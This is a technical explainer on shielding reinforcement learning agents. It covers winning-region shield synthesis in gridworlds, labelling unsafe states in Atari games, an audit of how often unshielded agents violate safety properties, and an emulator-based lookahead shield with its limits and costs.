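# Shielding reinforcement learning agents in Atari and other pixel-based environments

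## What a shield does in a gridworld and what it needs to know

A shield is a program that sits between a reinforcement learning agent and its environment, checks each action the agent proposes, and replaces any that could break a stated safety rule. It doesn't use the agent's internals, so the agent can be a small table of numbers or a deep neural network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs.

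A simple test case for shielding is a gridworld, a map of squares on which a robot moves one square at a time. A designer can list every square and every possible move, then use that list to compute a shield that provably prevents the robot from making unsafe moves, starting with the first training step. An agent that plays Atari games receives a picture instead of such a list. Shields for these agents differ mainly in what they use in place of the list and in how much of the safety guarantee they preserve.

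### The loop and the rule

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. Over many steps, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ on average. The factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Maximizing this sum does not rule out accidents, and an agent that learns about lava only from negative rewards has to fall in before it can learn to avoid it.

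The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$ with a starting state $s_0$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, and a transition function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the model assumes this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The agent sees the state itself in an MDP, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it sees only an observation that the environment produces from the state. Several states can produce the same observation, so an agent may have to remember earlier observations to act well.

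A safety property is a rule that some bad state must never occur. Shielding papers usually write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. "Always not in lava" becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg \mathit{lava}$, where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step from now on" and $\neg$ means "not". Any run that breaks a safety property does so at a specific step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "Eventually reach the exit" is not a safety property, because a robot that has not reached the exit yet may still reach it later.

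Some safety properties depend on earlier steps. In one of the gridworlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so whether the square is safe depends on how long the robot has been there. The designer therefore adds a small automaton that counts these steps and combines its state with the robot's position. In the combined model, the rule is again a list of forbidden states. The labelling function, $L: S \to \{\text{safe}, \text{unsafe}\}$, marks each state as safe or unsafe.

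### Before the agent chooses, or after

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A shield placed before the agent removes the unsafe actions at every step and the agent picks from the rest, so the agent must be able to work with a changing list of actions. A shield placed after the agent lets the chosen action through if it is safe and substitutes a safe one otherwise. This works even for a trained policy that no longer learns, and the agent needs no information about the shield. To keep the substitute close to the agent's choice, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and picks one of its own only if every ranked action is unsafe.

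Both placements rest on the same set of safe actions for each state.

### Building the shield by deletion

The designer computes a classical shield before the agent acts, using the safety property and an abstraction, which is a smaller model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank to show how much the abstraction can leave out. The agent has to learn how the heating cost depends on the water level, which is not known in advance, but the abstraction can omit this relationship. It specifies that the tank holds 100 litres, that between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, that between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and that the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Combining the abstraction with the rule that the tank must neither overflow nor run dry gives a model of 602 states.

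The combined model then becomes a game between two players. One chooses the agent's actions. The other plays the environment and may choose any outcome that the abstraction permits, however unlikely. Probabilities drop out at this point: an outcome is possible or it is not. Write $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ for the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$. The computation starts with all states that carry the label "safe" and then deletes, round after round, every state from which no action is sure to stay among the states that remain:

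$$W_0 = \{\, s \in S : L(s) = \text{safe} \,\}$$

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{there is an } a \in A \text{ with } \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_i \,\}$$

When a round deletes nothing, the computation stops. With finitely many states it has to stop, since every earlier round removes at least one. What remains is the winning region $W$, the set of states from which some way of acting keeps the system safe for ever. In state $s$ the finished shield allows exactly the actions

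$$\mathrm{Allowed}(s) = \{\, a \in A : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) writes the same condition as a single equation and defines the winning region as its largest solution. It has to be the largest because the empty set also solves the equation, and choosing it would mean treating every state as lost.

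*GenSys* (2021), which describes a tool for computing winning regions, uses the fact that from any state left after $i$ rounds, the agent can stay safe for at least $i$ more steps. The computation is modest as long as the states can be listed. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes it as proportional to the number of states.

For the water tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the requirement that the valve stay open for three seconds once opened, which could add 6 litres if water flows in at the maximum 2 litres per second and none flows out. Similarly, when the level is low, the shield opens the valve early enough to prevent the tank from running dry and keeps it open until the level is back at 4 litres.

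### A conveyor belt that ends in acid

A corridor shows the deletion at work. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a robot near a conveyor belt that carries whatever steps on it into a vat of acid. In a one-dimensional version with a belt of $k = 4$ squares, the corridor looks like this:

`floor – floor – floor – b4 – b3 – b2 – b1 – acid`

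On the floor the robot can move left, move right or stay. On the belt its actions have no effect, and it moves one square to the right at every step. The only forbidden state is the acid. Every belt square, including b1 and b4, is dry, so the labelling function marks the whole belt as safe.

| Round | Deleted | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| start | acid | floor, b4, b3, b2, b1 |
| 1 | b1 | floor, b4, b3, b2 |
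| 2 | b2 | floor, b4, b3 |
| 3 | b3 | floor, b4 |
| 4 | b4 | floor |
| 5 | nothing | floor |

Round 1 deletes only b1, because every action there leads to acid. Every action on b2 then leads to a deleted square, so round 2 deletes b2. The deletion moves up the belt one square per round, so a belt of length $k$ takes $k$ rounds. It stops at the floor, where the robot can always stay put. The resulting shield blocks only one action, "right" on the last floor square.

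Many shields for video games cannot run the deletion to its end. They look a fixed number of steps ahead, the lookahead horizon $H$, and allow an action if they find a way to stay safe for that long. Suppose such a shield counts its $H$ steps from the square on which the proposed action lands. It then allows the step onto the belt exactly when the first belt square is still there after $H$ rounds of deletion, which is the case whenever $k$ exceeds $H$. With $k = 4$ and $H = 3$, the shield follows the robot from b4 to b3, b2 and b1, finds no acid, and lets it go. One step later the acid comes into range and every action leads there. (A shield that counts the proposed step as the first of its $H$ makes the same mistake on a belt one square shorter.)

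The weaker guarantee, called bounded safety, covers only the next $H$ steps. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) defines a policy as bounded safe if it picks an action that starts a safe path of length $H$ whenever such a path exists. On a long enough belt, the robot satisfies this definition and still ends up in the acid. It can step on because a safe path of length $H$ exists at that point, and near the end no safe path of that length exists, so any action satisfies the definition. A longer horizon helps only if it covers the longest belt in the environment, and a designer without a model of the environment does not know how long that belt is.

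### Why the full shield is correct

A shielded run that starts in the winning region $W$ stays safe forever. Every state in $W$ has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in $W$, because the deletion would otherwise have removed that state. The shield allows only such actions, so it always has one to allow. The run therefore never leaves $W$, where every state is safe. The proof assumes nothing about the learner, so it covers an untrained network as well as a trained one.

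Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. If it blocks an action, some outcome of that action lies outside $W$, and from there the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps, whatever the agent does. They construct an MDP that fits the abstraction and gives every permitted outcome a positive probability. Allowing the blocked action in that MDP creates a nonzero chance of a violation, so no correct shield built on the same abstraction could be more lenient. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, shows that the least intrusive correct shield placed before the agent is unique, and that those placed after it can differ only in which safe action they substitute. He also found that an earlier definition wrongly required the shield to allow a run that enters a lost state but avoids a violation because the environment doesn't force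 one. For example, a robot that steps onto the belt during a power cut may be unharmed, but a sound shield still has to block that step.

The guarantee is only as good as what goes into it, and the corridor makes it easy to break each part in turn.

**The true current state.** The shield looks up the allowed actions for the robot's current square. If a camera places the robot one square too far to the left, the shield permits "right" on the last floor square and the robot moves into the acid, even though the proof still holds for the square the camera reported. This mismatch between the true state and the state a program reads is a perception error. If a shield has only a set of possible states, it can restrict the agent to actions allowed in all of them, but there may be none. Cano Córdoba gives an example with delayed observations in which one of two actions is unsafe in some of the possible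 current states and the other is unsafe in the rest. An agent that remembers its last action can tell which case it is in, but without that memory no safe strategy exists.

**A correct labelling function.** If the designer labels the acid as water, the first set $W_0$ contains it and the deletion removes nothing.

**The abstraction must include every possible transition.** Suppose the last floor square is wet, and any action there may slide the robot onto the belt. If the abstraction includes the slide, the computation removes that square in round $k+1$, and the shield stops the robot one square earlier. The square stays in $W$ if the abstraction omits the slide. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, the shield wins if the environment does something the abstraction rules out. Their theorem therefore rules out violations only while the environment follows the abstraction.

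The opposite error, treating safe cells as unsafe, doesn't endanger the agent but can make a shield impossible to build. Brorholt and colleagues describe a system that circles a round obstacle without ever touching it. On a grid of square cells, one cell counts as leading to another if any point in it can reach the other. With 16 large cells, every cell contains some point that leads to a cell already found unsafe, so the deletion removes them all and no shield exists, although the real system is safe from every starting point outside the obstacle. When the grid instead divides the space by angle and distance from the centre, its lines follow the motion, and the deletion removes only the obstacle's own cells.

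By construction, the agent always has a safe action available inside $W$. This requires that $W$ is not empty and that the run starts in it. No shield can keep a robot safe if it starts on b2, because b2 is outside $W$.

In a gridworld, a designer can meet all of these conditions by reading the map. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for a 9×9 grid with walls and bombs in 2 seconds, and one for a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent in 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded agents collected negative rewards, which mark violations in these grids. The 2018 AAAI version of their paper adds an 18×5 maze modelled on Pac-Man. Its shield took under 7 seconds to compute, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode on. They report reward curves but no separate count of violations. With an exact model, however, the safety claim rests on the proof, and the curves are only consistent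 with it. They say the main drawback of their method, which they consider unavoidable, is that someone must already have at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

### What an Atari game shows and what it hides

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software, called ALE, that research agents usually use to play Atari games. ALE wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem with observations, actions, a score and an end. *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes it as a standard benchmark. It is well known partly because of a 2013 experiment in which a neural network learned seven of the games from the screen and beat an expert human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong.

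The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, and its game cartridges typically hold 2 to 4 kilobytes. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with 128 colours, and it refreshes 60 times a second. The joystick has three positions on each axis and one button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions, including doing nothing. Many games respond to fewer.

According to Giacobbe and Kroening, a game's full state consists of the contents of the 128 bytes of memory together with some registers and timers, and this state determines the picture. The games are also deterministic once they have started, although ALE can add randomness, for instance by repeating the agent's previous action at random. In principle, an Atari game is therefore a finite MDP like the corridor, but a much larger one. The memory alone has $2^{1024}$ possible contents, about $10^{308}$, whereas the water tank has 602 states.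 A game reaches only a fraction of these, but nobody has a list of which ones. Searching forward from the present state is also impractical. Bellemare and colleagues calculate that looking one second ahead through all 18 actions at every frame would take about $10^{75}$ simulation steps.

One second is also short compared with the time that can pass in these games between a fatal mistake and the failure it causes. In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that must surface before its air runs out. Once the submarine is too deep to surface with the air it has left, no action can save it, and the mistake that put it there may have happened many seconds earlier.

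The screen alone does not show the true current state. Goodall and Belardinelli model Atari as a POMDP because an agent that receives only pixels has no access to the emulator's memory, and one image can correspond to many underlying states. For example, a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Remembering earlier frames recovers much of the missing information. Giacobbe and Kroening note that because the games are deterministic, the full history of images and actions can serve as the state of an MDP, though this MDP has far too many states for any designer to tabulate.

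The pixels are also unlabeled. An image may contain evidence of a violation, such as a submarine with an empty air gauge, but a program has to detect it. ALE does report the score and the number of lives, which it reads from two fixed memory addresses rather than from the image. Even the complete memory, which holds the full state of the game, is of little use to a shield until someone knows what the bytes mean. When Bellemare and colleagues gave a learning agent all 1,024 bits of memory instead of the image, it did no better than agents that used the screen. In Seaquest it averaged 594 points, against 665 for the best screen-based method.

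The abstraction is missing for Atari games. The rules for how one state follows another are in the cartridge's code, which ALE runs as a black box. The proof must cover every transition that could happen, and no amount of recorded play can establish what those are, because a recording shows only the transitions that occurred.

Finally, a shield needs a safe action for the agent to take. The agent always has 18 actions to choose from, including doing nothing, but doing nothing in front of an approaching car is not safe. Which actions are safe depends on the winning region, and computing that region requires labels and transitions that the screen does not provide. Some properties may even be impossible to maintain from the opening frame, so no shield could enforce them. A shield for Atari has to get the missing knowledge from another source: running the emulator ahead, a handwritten model,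 an object detector, a neural network's probabilities, or a learned model of the game.

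## Marking unsafe states in Atari games, and how often unshielded agents reach them

To shield an Atari agent, someone must first decide which game states are unsafe and write a program that recognises them. Giacobbe and Kroening, whose shield looks ahead by running the game emulator, did this by hand for 43 safety properties, covering 31 games according to their introduction and 30 according to a later section. Some properties, such as not losing a life, apply to many games, while others are specific to one, such as the rule in Freeway that the bird crossing the road must avoid the cars.

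They call their choice of safety properties "highly subjective". They chose properties that a highly reliable agent should satisfy at all times, and some are very strict. One Bowling property, for example, marks as unsafe any state in which the player fails to score a strike.

### Lives, score and pixels

Giacobbe and Kroening's labelling functions identify unsafe states from the past actions, the video frames, the life counter and the rewards. They don't use the console's memory, which would be the natural place to look, because Giacobbe and Kroening found it too hard to interpret correctly, even for simple properties.

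The simplest functions mark a state as unsafe if the life counter is lower than in the previous state. This works in any game with a life counter, but it doesn't show how the player lost the life.

Other labelling functions use the score. In Boxing, the opponent wins by knockout after landing 100 hits, and the agent loses points only when it is hit. The labelling function therefore adds up only the negative rewards and marks the state as unsafe when the sum reaches −100. It can't use the net score, because an agent that has landed 60 hits and taken 100 has a net score of only −40.

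Some hazards can't be identified from the lives or the score. In Assault, a shooting game, the player loses a life when hit by an enemy or when the gun overheats from too much firing, so a lost life doesn't reveal the cause. The screen shows a heat bar in the lower right corner, and the labelling function for overheating uses the image. Such functions check for particular colours at particular places or track objects across the screen. Atari graphics are simple enough for this to run in real time, but Giacobbe and Kroening warn that pixel labels took by far the most work and are the most prone to mistakes. They don't report how often the labels are wrong.

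### Shallow and minimal properties

Giacobbe and Kroening single out two groups of properties that they expect a competent agent to satisfy. A property is shallow if its violations are always caused by recent actions, meaning that for every unsafe state in a run, the agent could still have stayed safe from some state at most 10 frames (a sixth of a second) earlier. In the corridor example, the property would be shallow if the conveyor belt were at most nine squares long.

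Overheating in Assault is shallow, because the agent can prevent it by not firing, even on the last frame before the gun would overheat. Stepping out of bounds in Double Dunk, a basketball game, is also shallow, because the player can stay on the court by moving the other way a few frames earlier.

A property is minimal if an agent must satisfy it to score even 10% of the human reference level. In Bowling, for example, the agent must not miss all the pins. Minimal properties tend to be easy, but they need not be shallow. A bad throw in Bowling happens hundreds of frames before the ball misses the pins.

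### Joining labels into formulas

Later work treats these labels as true-or-false statements and combines them. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the formula $\neg\mathit{hit} \wedge \neg\mathit{overheat}$ for Assault, where $\wedge$ means "and". A state violates the formula if an enemy laser hits the player or the gun overheats.

Seaquest needs a longer formula. Besides surfacing for air, the player rescues divers and shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and surfacing without a diver on board costs a life. The formula in this paper, from April 2023, is

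$$\begin{aligned}\Phi ={} & \big(\mathit{surface} \Rightarrow (\mathit{diver} \wedge \mathit{low\text{-}oxygen}) \vee \mathit{very\text{-}low\text{-}oxygen} \vee \mathit{six\text{-}divers}\big) \\ & \wedge \neg\mathit{out\text{-}of\text{-}oxygen} \wedge \neg\mathit{hit}.\end{aligned}$$

The arrow means "only if" and $\vee$ means "or". Oxygen counts as low below 16 units and very low below 4. The formula forbids surfacing with one diver while the tank is still fairly full, because Goodall and Belardinelli think this makes the game harder than it needs to be.

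In July 2023, in the paper on approximate model-based shielding, Goodall and Belardinelli replaced it with a simpler formula:

$$\Psi = (\mathit{surface} \Rightarrow \mathit{diver}) \wedge \neg\mathit{hit} \wedge \neg\mathit{out\text{-}of\text{-}oxygen}.$$

Neither formula is stricter than the other. Each forbids something that the other allows:

| The submarine surfaces with | April 2023 | July 2023 |
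|---|---|---|
| one diver, 40 units of oxygen | violation | allowed |
| one diver, 10 units | allowed | allowed |
| no diver, 3 units | allowed | violation |
| no diver, 40 units | violation | violation |
| six divers, 40 units | allowed | allowed |

The violation counts in the two papers are therefore not comparable. Over 40 million frames of training, an unshielded agent committed 15,697 violations in the April paper and 73,641 in the July paper. The agents also used different versions of the learning algorithm (DreamerV2 and DreamerV3).

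The July paper also has formulas for four other games. The Double Dunk formula forbids stepping out of bounds and shooting before clearing the ball, and the formula for Enduro, a racing game, forbids crashing the car.

All these formulas judge one state at a time. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, add two Seaquest rules that depend on what happened earlier. Under one of them, a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within 30 steps, or about two seconds:

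$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{diver} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}^{\le 30}\,\mathit{surface}),$$

where $\mathbf{F}^{\le 30}$ means "at some point within the next 30 steps". Enforcing it takes an automaton with 31 states to keep track of the time, much like the counter for the bomb squares in the gridworld. The rule also conflicts with the April formula. A submarine that picks up its first diver with a full tank has to surface within two seconds under the 2026 rule, and the April formula forbids exactly that.

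Their other rule allows the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, once it has left the surface for the first time. It also forbids running out of oxygen and being hit. The part about surfacing reads

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\mathit{surface} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\neg\mathit{surface}) \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{surface} \Rightarrow \mathit{diver})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". Taken literally, this is too strict. The inner $\mathbf{G}$ includes the present step, when the submarine is still at the surface, so a submarine that starts the game there without a diver breaks the rule on its first dive. Another $\mathbf{X}$ before the inner $\mathbf{G}$ would fix this. The low violation rates in the paper suggest that the automaton implements the intended rule, but the example shows that a formula can go wrong even if every label in it is correct.

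### Labels from the game's memory

Reading the memory has become easier since 2021. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out where 44 games store the position, size and type of their objects. They had people, random agents and trained agents play the games while a colour-based program tracked the objects on the screen. They then looked for correlations between each object's properties and each of the 128 bytes of memory. They could also change a byte and see how the image changed.

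A designer often has to decode the game's memory as well as find the right byte. In Kangaroo, the player's position depends on several memory values, including a code for the height, and in other games a single byte combines an object's type with its orientation or offset. OCAtari includes a decoding program for each game but doesn't define safety properties. A designer can build labels from the program's output, for example by marking a state as unsafe if a shark and the submarine overlap.

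To check the decoding, Delfosse and colleagues compared it with the colour-based program over 500 frames per agent and game. Two detections counted as the same object if their centres were within 5 pixels. For seven of the games they give F1 scores, which account for both missed and surplus detections and reach 100% for perfect agreement. The scores averaged 93.9% and ranged from 87.4% in Ms. Pac-Man to 99.3% in Tennis.

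Many of the mismatches come from the image. Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, so some frames don't show them even though the memory still holds their positions. Objects overlap and hide each other. In many games the picture freezes after the player dies, and some objects disappear for a few frames although the memory has not changed. In Space Invaders, colour-based detection can pick up objects that have already exploded. A pixel label that depends on such an object is wrong in these frames.

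The scores are less informative about labels built on the decoded memory, because they measure agreement between two programs rather than the accuracy of either. A tolerance of 5 pixels is also generous for a label that has to distinguish a collision from a near miss.

### What a wrong label does to a shield

If a labelling function misses an unsafe state, the shield treats that state as safe, as with the acid labelled as water in the corridor. A shield that simulates the next few steps will not detect a violation when the simulation passes through that state.

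This kind of error is hard to notice because researchers often count violations with the same labelling function that the shield uses. Giacobbe and Kroening do this, as do Goodall and Belardinelli, who reuse the same labels. If the function misses an overheating, the shield fails to prevent it and the violation count omits it, so the published rate can be lower than the true one. Finding the error requires an independent check, such as having a person watch recorded games or comparing the labels with the game's memory.

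When safe states are wrongly marked unsafe, the shield blocks harmless actions, and there may be no winning region left, as with the coarse grid around the round obstacle.

A label can also be correct but late. Suppose a game lowers the life counter $d$ steps after a fatal collision. A shield that looks $H$ steps ahead then detects the collision at most $H - d$ steps before it happens, and gives no advance warning if $d$ is at least $H$.

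When a safety rule depends on earlier frames, one mislabeled frame can affect later results. Under the 30-step rule for Seaquest, a frame mislabeled as having a diver on board starts a countdown, and the automaton records a violation unless the submarine surfaces in time. A real countdown is canceled if a frame is mislabeled as showing the submarine at the surface. Shields that use a learned model of the game also learn these errors, because the network is trained to predict the labels it receives.

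### What the unshielded agents did

Giacobbe and Kroening used their labels to test agents that other researchers had trained. They gathered 29 algorithms and ranked them by the number of games in which each placed among the top five. They kept the top-ranked algorithms that had published, fully trained agents: A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow. They added DQN, the older method behind the first well-known Atari results, for comparison. Some algorithms had more than one implementation, so there were seven sets of agents. Testing each set on 43 properties gave 301 analyses.

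In each analysis, the agent played from 30 starting states. An agent satisfied a property only if none of the 30 runs violated it, which happened in 72 of the 301 analyses (24%). Of the 43 properties, 24 were violated by all seven sets of agents, and only four were satisfied by all seven. Three of those four are minimal properties. According to Giacobbe and Kroening, an agent can't make progress in the game without satisfying the minimal properties, so training for reward also teaches it to satisfy them.

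How hard an unsafe state is for a human player to avoid did not reliably predict whether agents avoided it. Some agents got through certain games without losing a life, yet every one of them overheated the gun in Assault, even though not firing is enough to prevent overheating.

Most analyses ended with either 30 safe runs or none. For at least 26 of the properties, the DQN agent that Giacobbe and Kroening later shielded never completed a safe run without the shield. The same was true of the IQN agent for at least 21 properties, although IQN had the most safe runs of all the algorithms. No algorithm reached a safety score of 50%, so the counts don't support Giacobbe and Kroening's conclusion that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time and that violations are relatively rare.

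Agents with higher rewards also tended to have more safe runs, with a correlation of 0.69. Part of this correlation is expected, because several labels are based on the score and losing lives usually shortens a game. At this level of correlation, agents can still score well and play unsafely. In individual runs, Giacobbe and Kroening saw agents handle complicated, risky situations correctly and then fail in simple ones. They suspect this happens because training rewards good results on average, while a safety property has to hold every time.

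How closely reward and safety align also depends on the property. Goodall and Belardinelli found in 2026 that an unconstrained DreamerV3 agent rarely violated their first Seaquest rule, which allows surfacing only with a diver. They attributed this to the rule being close to ideal play.

### What "exact" means in this audit

Giacobbe and Kroening describe their method as the first exact one for analysing the safety of Atari agents. The analysis is exact only for runs from 30 starting states, which differ only in how many times the emulator performs "no operation" before the agent takes over. The trained agent and the game are both deterministic, so each starting state leads to exactly one run. Playing all 30 runs to the end therefore covers everything that can happen from these states, with no sampling error.

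The result does not apply to other sources of randomness. ALE's sticky actions repeat the agent's previous action with a fixed probability, often 25%, and can in theory repeat it any number of times. With the random frame skips in OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments, each action lasts three, four or five frames. A run of $n$ decisions then has up to $3^n$ variants, or about 3.5 billion after 20 decisions, which take little more than a second of play. The starting state also depends on a random seed. Giacobbe and Kroening also limited episodes to five minutes, so they would not have counted violations after that point.

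A broader test could turn any of the 72 passes into failures, because 30 safe runs don't rule out an unsafe 31st. The existing failures would stand whatever starting states were added, since one unsafe run is enough to show that an agent violates a property.

These verdicts hold only if the labels are right, because a single frame wrongly marked unsafe is enough to fail an agent. At four frames per decision, a five-minute game has about 4,500 decisions. If a labelling function raised a false alarm at random once in 10,000 decisions, it would fail about 36% of safe five-minute runs, and an agent would almost never complete 30 runs without a false alarm. Labels based on lives or score carry little of this risk, but false alarms need to be ruled out for verdicts that depend on pixels.

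### A harder test from 2025

We can also learn little from the 30 starting states about why an agent stays safe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of trained agents on altered versions of their games. The software used, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the game's memory during play and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most of the variations make the game easier. In one version of Freeway all the cars stand still, and in one version of Pong the opponent stops moving whenever the ball flies towards the agent.

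The researchers compared agents and people on 15 of these variations. The people practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, and their scores then rose on 13 of the variations. IMPALA, the deep learning agent that coped best, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15. In Pong, one reason is that the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents learn to judge the ball's position from the paddle's. They therefore miss the ball when the paddle stops moving.

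Blüml and colleagues measured scores, not safety violations, so their results don't show how many of the 43 properties these agents would break. But the results show that an agent can depend on a cue that happens to accompany the right action. Such an agent could pass all 30 runs of the earlier audit, because a few extra "no operation" steps at the start leave the cue in place.

Some of the variations would also cause labelling errors. HackAtari can recolour objects, and a labelling function that searches for a fixed colour would then miss them. A function that reads positions from memory would still work as long as the relevant bytes encoded those positions in the same way.

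## Looking ahead by running the game emulator

Giacobbe and Kroening suspected that looking a short way ahead would be enough to avoid simple failures such as overheating the gun in Assault. They had no model of the games, but they could run the emulator to see where an action leads before the agent takes it.

The bounded-prescience shield tries out actions in the emulator and blocks those that make a violation within $H$ steps unavoidable. It needs no abstraction or list of states and works with trained agents as they are.

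### The search

ALE can save the emulator's state and restore it later. According to Bellemare and colleagues, a saved state includes the contents of the memory, the registers and the address counters, so a program can play ahead and then return to exactly the same moment. At each decision, the shield goes through these steps:

1. Save the current state.
2. Play the agent's preferred action in the emulator, then let the agent choose the following actions until $H$ steps have passed. Check every state on the way with the labelling function.
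3. If all of them are safe, restore the saved state and execute the preferred action.
4. If one of them is unsafe, roll the emulator back and try other actions after the first one. A single safe path of $H$ steps is enough to allow the preferred action.
5. If no safe path starts with the preferred action, test the agent's second choice in the same way, then the third, and so on.
6. If no action starts a safe path, execute the agent's preferred action after all.

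The ranking in step 5 needs no extra computation, because the last layer of each agent's network already scores every action. The shield also keeps a record of unsafe paths from one decision to the next.

Giacobbe and Kroening illustrate the shield with two scenes from Freeway. In the first, the bird has room, and the shield allows both "up" and "down". In the second, the shield blocks "up" because it would take the bird in front of a car. Suppose the agent in the second scene prefers "up", then waiting, then "down". The shield first simulates "up", and the car hits the bird on the second step. The shield rolls back to the end of the first step and tries waiting or going down, but the bird is already in the lane and the car still hits it. Since every continuation of "up" fails, the shield simulates waiting as the first move, finds five steps without a collision, restores the saved state and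 makes the bird wait.

The paper's introduction describes a shield that allows an action only if all its continuations are safe, but the formal definition requires just one safe continuation. Suppose the gun in Assault is three shots from overheating and the shield looks five steps ahead. The stricter test would reject every action, because whatever the agent does first, it could then fire four times in a row and overheat the gun. The shield would return control to the agent, even though the agent could stop firing.

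### What bounded safety certifies

Bounded safety requires a policy $\pi$ to meet one of two conditions in every state $s$. With $\mathrm{Paths}_H(s)$ for the set of all paths of length $H$ from $s$, they are

$$\begin{aligned}&\big(\exists \rho \in \mathrm{Paths}_H(s): \rho \text{ is safe and starts with } \pi(s)\big) \\ \lor\ &\big(\forall \rho \in \mathrm{Paths}_H(s): \rho \text{ is unsafe}\big).\end{aligned}$$

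(The definition counts the states on a path, including the current one, so taken literally a path of length 5 has only four moves. The description of the algorithm and the cost estimate both count $H$ moves.)

The shielded agent meets this definition by construction. But as on the conveyor belt, the second condition means the certificate can hold even when the agent dies. That is reasonable for judging a single decision, since no other action would have saved the agent, but it ignores how the agent got into that position. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) calls a violation inevitable when no safe path is left.

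The first condition doesn't rule out getting into such a position, because being able to stay safe for the next $H$ steps doesn't guarantee safety after that. In a deterministic game, the set $W_i$ from the gridworld computation contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe for $i$ more steps. An allowed action leads to a state in $W_{H-1}$, because $H-1$ steps of the simulated path remain. At the next decision, the shield can find another safe path of $H$ steps only if that state is also in $W_H$, which may be smaller. If it isn't, the agent can no longer avoid failing within $H$ steps. The shield then returns control to the agent, which may fail even sooner than it has to.

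A classical shield avoids this trap by keeping the agent inside the winning region $W$. He and colleagues say that such a shield resembles a bounded-prescience shield with an infinite horizon.

For the shallow properties, whose violations always stem from the last 10 frames, bounded safety amounts to permanent safety if the shield looks at least 10 frames ahead, the game is deterministic, the labels are correct and the run starts in $W$. An agent that has left $W$ cannot return to it, because a safe state with a way back into $W$ would itself belong to $W$. Every path from there therefore reaches a violation within 10 frames. The shield finds all these violations and blocks any action that would take the agent out of $W$.

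The definition also always counts the final state of a game as safe, and a path that reaches it early needs no further steps. Under the overheating rule for Assault, losing the last life to an enemy therefore counts as safe. A shield that enforces only this rule could choose that outcome over a path on which the gun overheats.

### How much the search costs

With $n$ actions, the shield may have to check up to $n^H$ paths. With all 18 actions and $H = 5$, that is $18^5 = 1{,}889{,}568$ paths.

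The time this takes depends on the speed of the emulator, which Bellemare and colleagues reported as up to 6,000 frames per second in 2012. Agents commonly repeat each chosen action for four frames, so one path of five steps takes 20 frames, or about 3 milliseconds. The whole tree has about 2 million steps, even if paths that begin the same way share their first steps. At that speed, searching it would take about 22 minutes per decision. With $H = 3$ it would take 4 seconds, and with $H = 6$ nearly 7 hours.

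The shield usually needs far less computation than searching every path because it starts by assuming that the agent's own choices are safe. Giacobbe and Kroening observe that unsafe states are relatively rare and that a safe path can be found quickly from most states. As long as the agent's own path is safe, the shield simulates one path of $H$ steps instead of $18^H$ paths.

Many of the 18 actions also do the same thing. The Farama Foundation's *C++ Interface*, part of the current ALE documentation, distinguishes the full set of actions from a minimal set that leaves out duplicates and actions with no effect. In Freeway the bird can only go up, go down or wait, which leaves $3^5 = 243$ paths. During their searches, Bellemare and colleagues compared the emulator states that different actions led to, and if two actions produced the same state, they followed only one of them.

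The search takes longest when no safe path exists, because the shield has to try every path instead of stopping at the first safe one. Remembering unsafe paths avoids repeating this search at the following decisions. If every path from the current state reaches a violation within $H$ steps, then after one more move every remaining path reaches one within $H-1$ steps, and the shield has already explored those paths.

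Giacobbe and Kroening still found that the computation required grows exponentially with the horizon. Faster searches don't solve this problem for a shield, because they can miss safe paths. Bellemare and colleagues compared two programs that used the emulator to search for high-scoring actions. One built the full tree and could look only a third of a second ahead, which in many games was enough to avoid death "but little else". The other used UCT, which simulates promising branches more deeply, and averaged 5,132 points in Seaquest, against 288 for the full tree. A shield could use UCT to find a safe path far into the future, but because UCT skips branches, failing to find a safe path doesn't prove that none exists, and the shield might block a harmless action.

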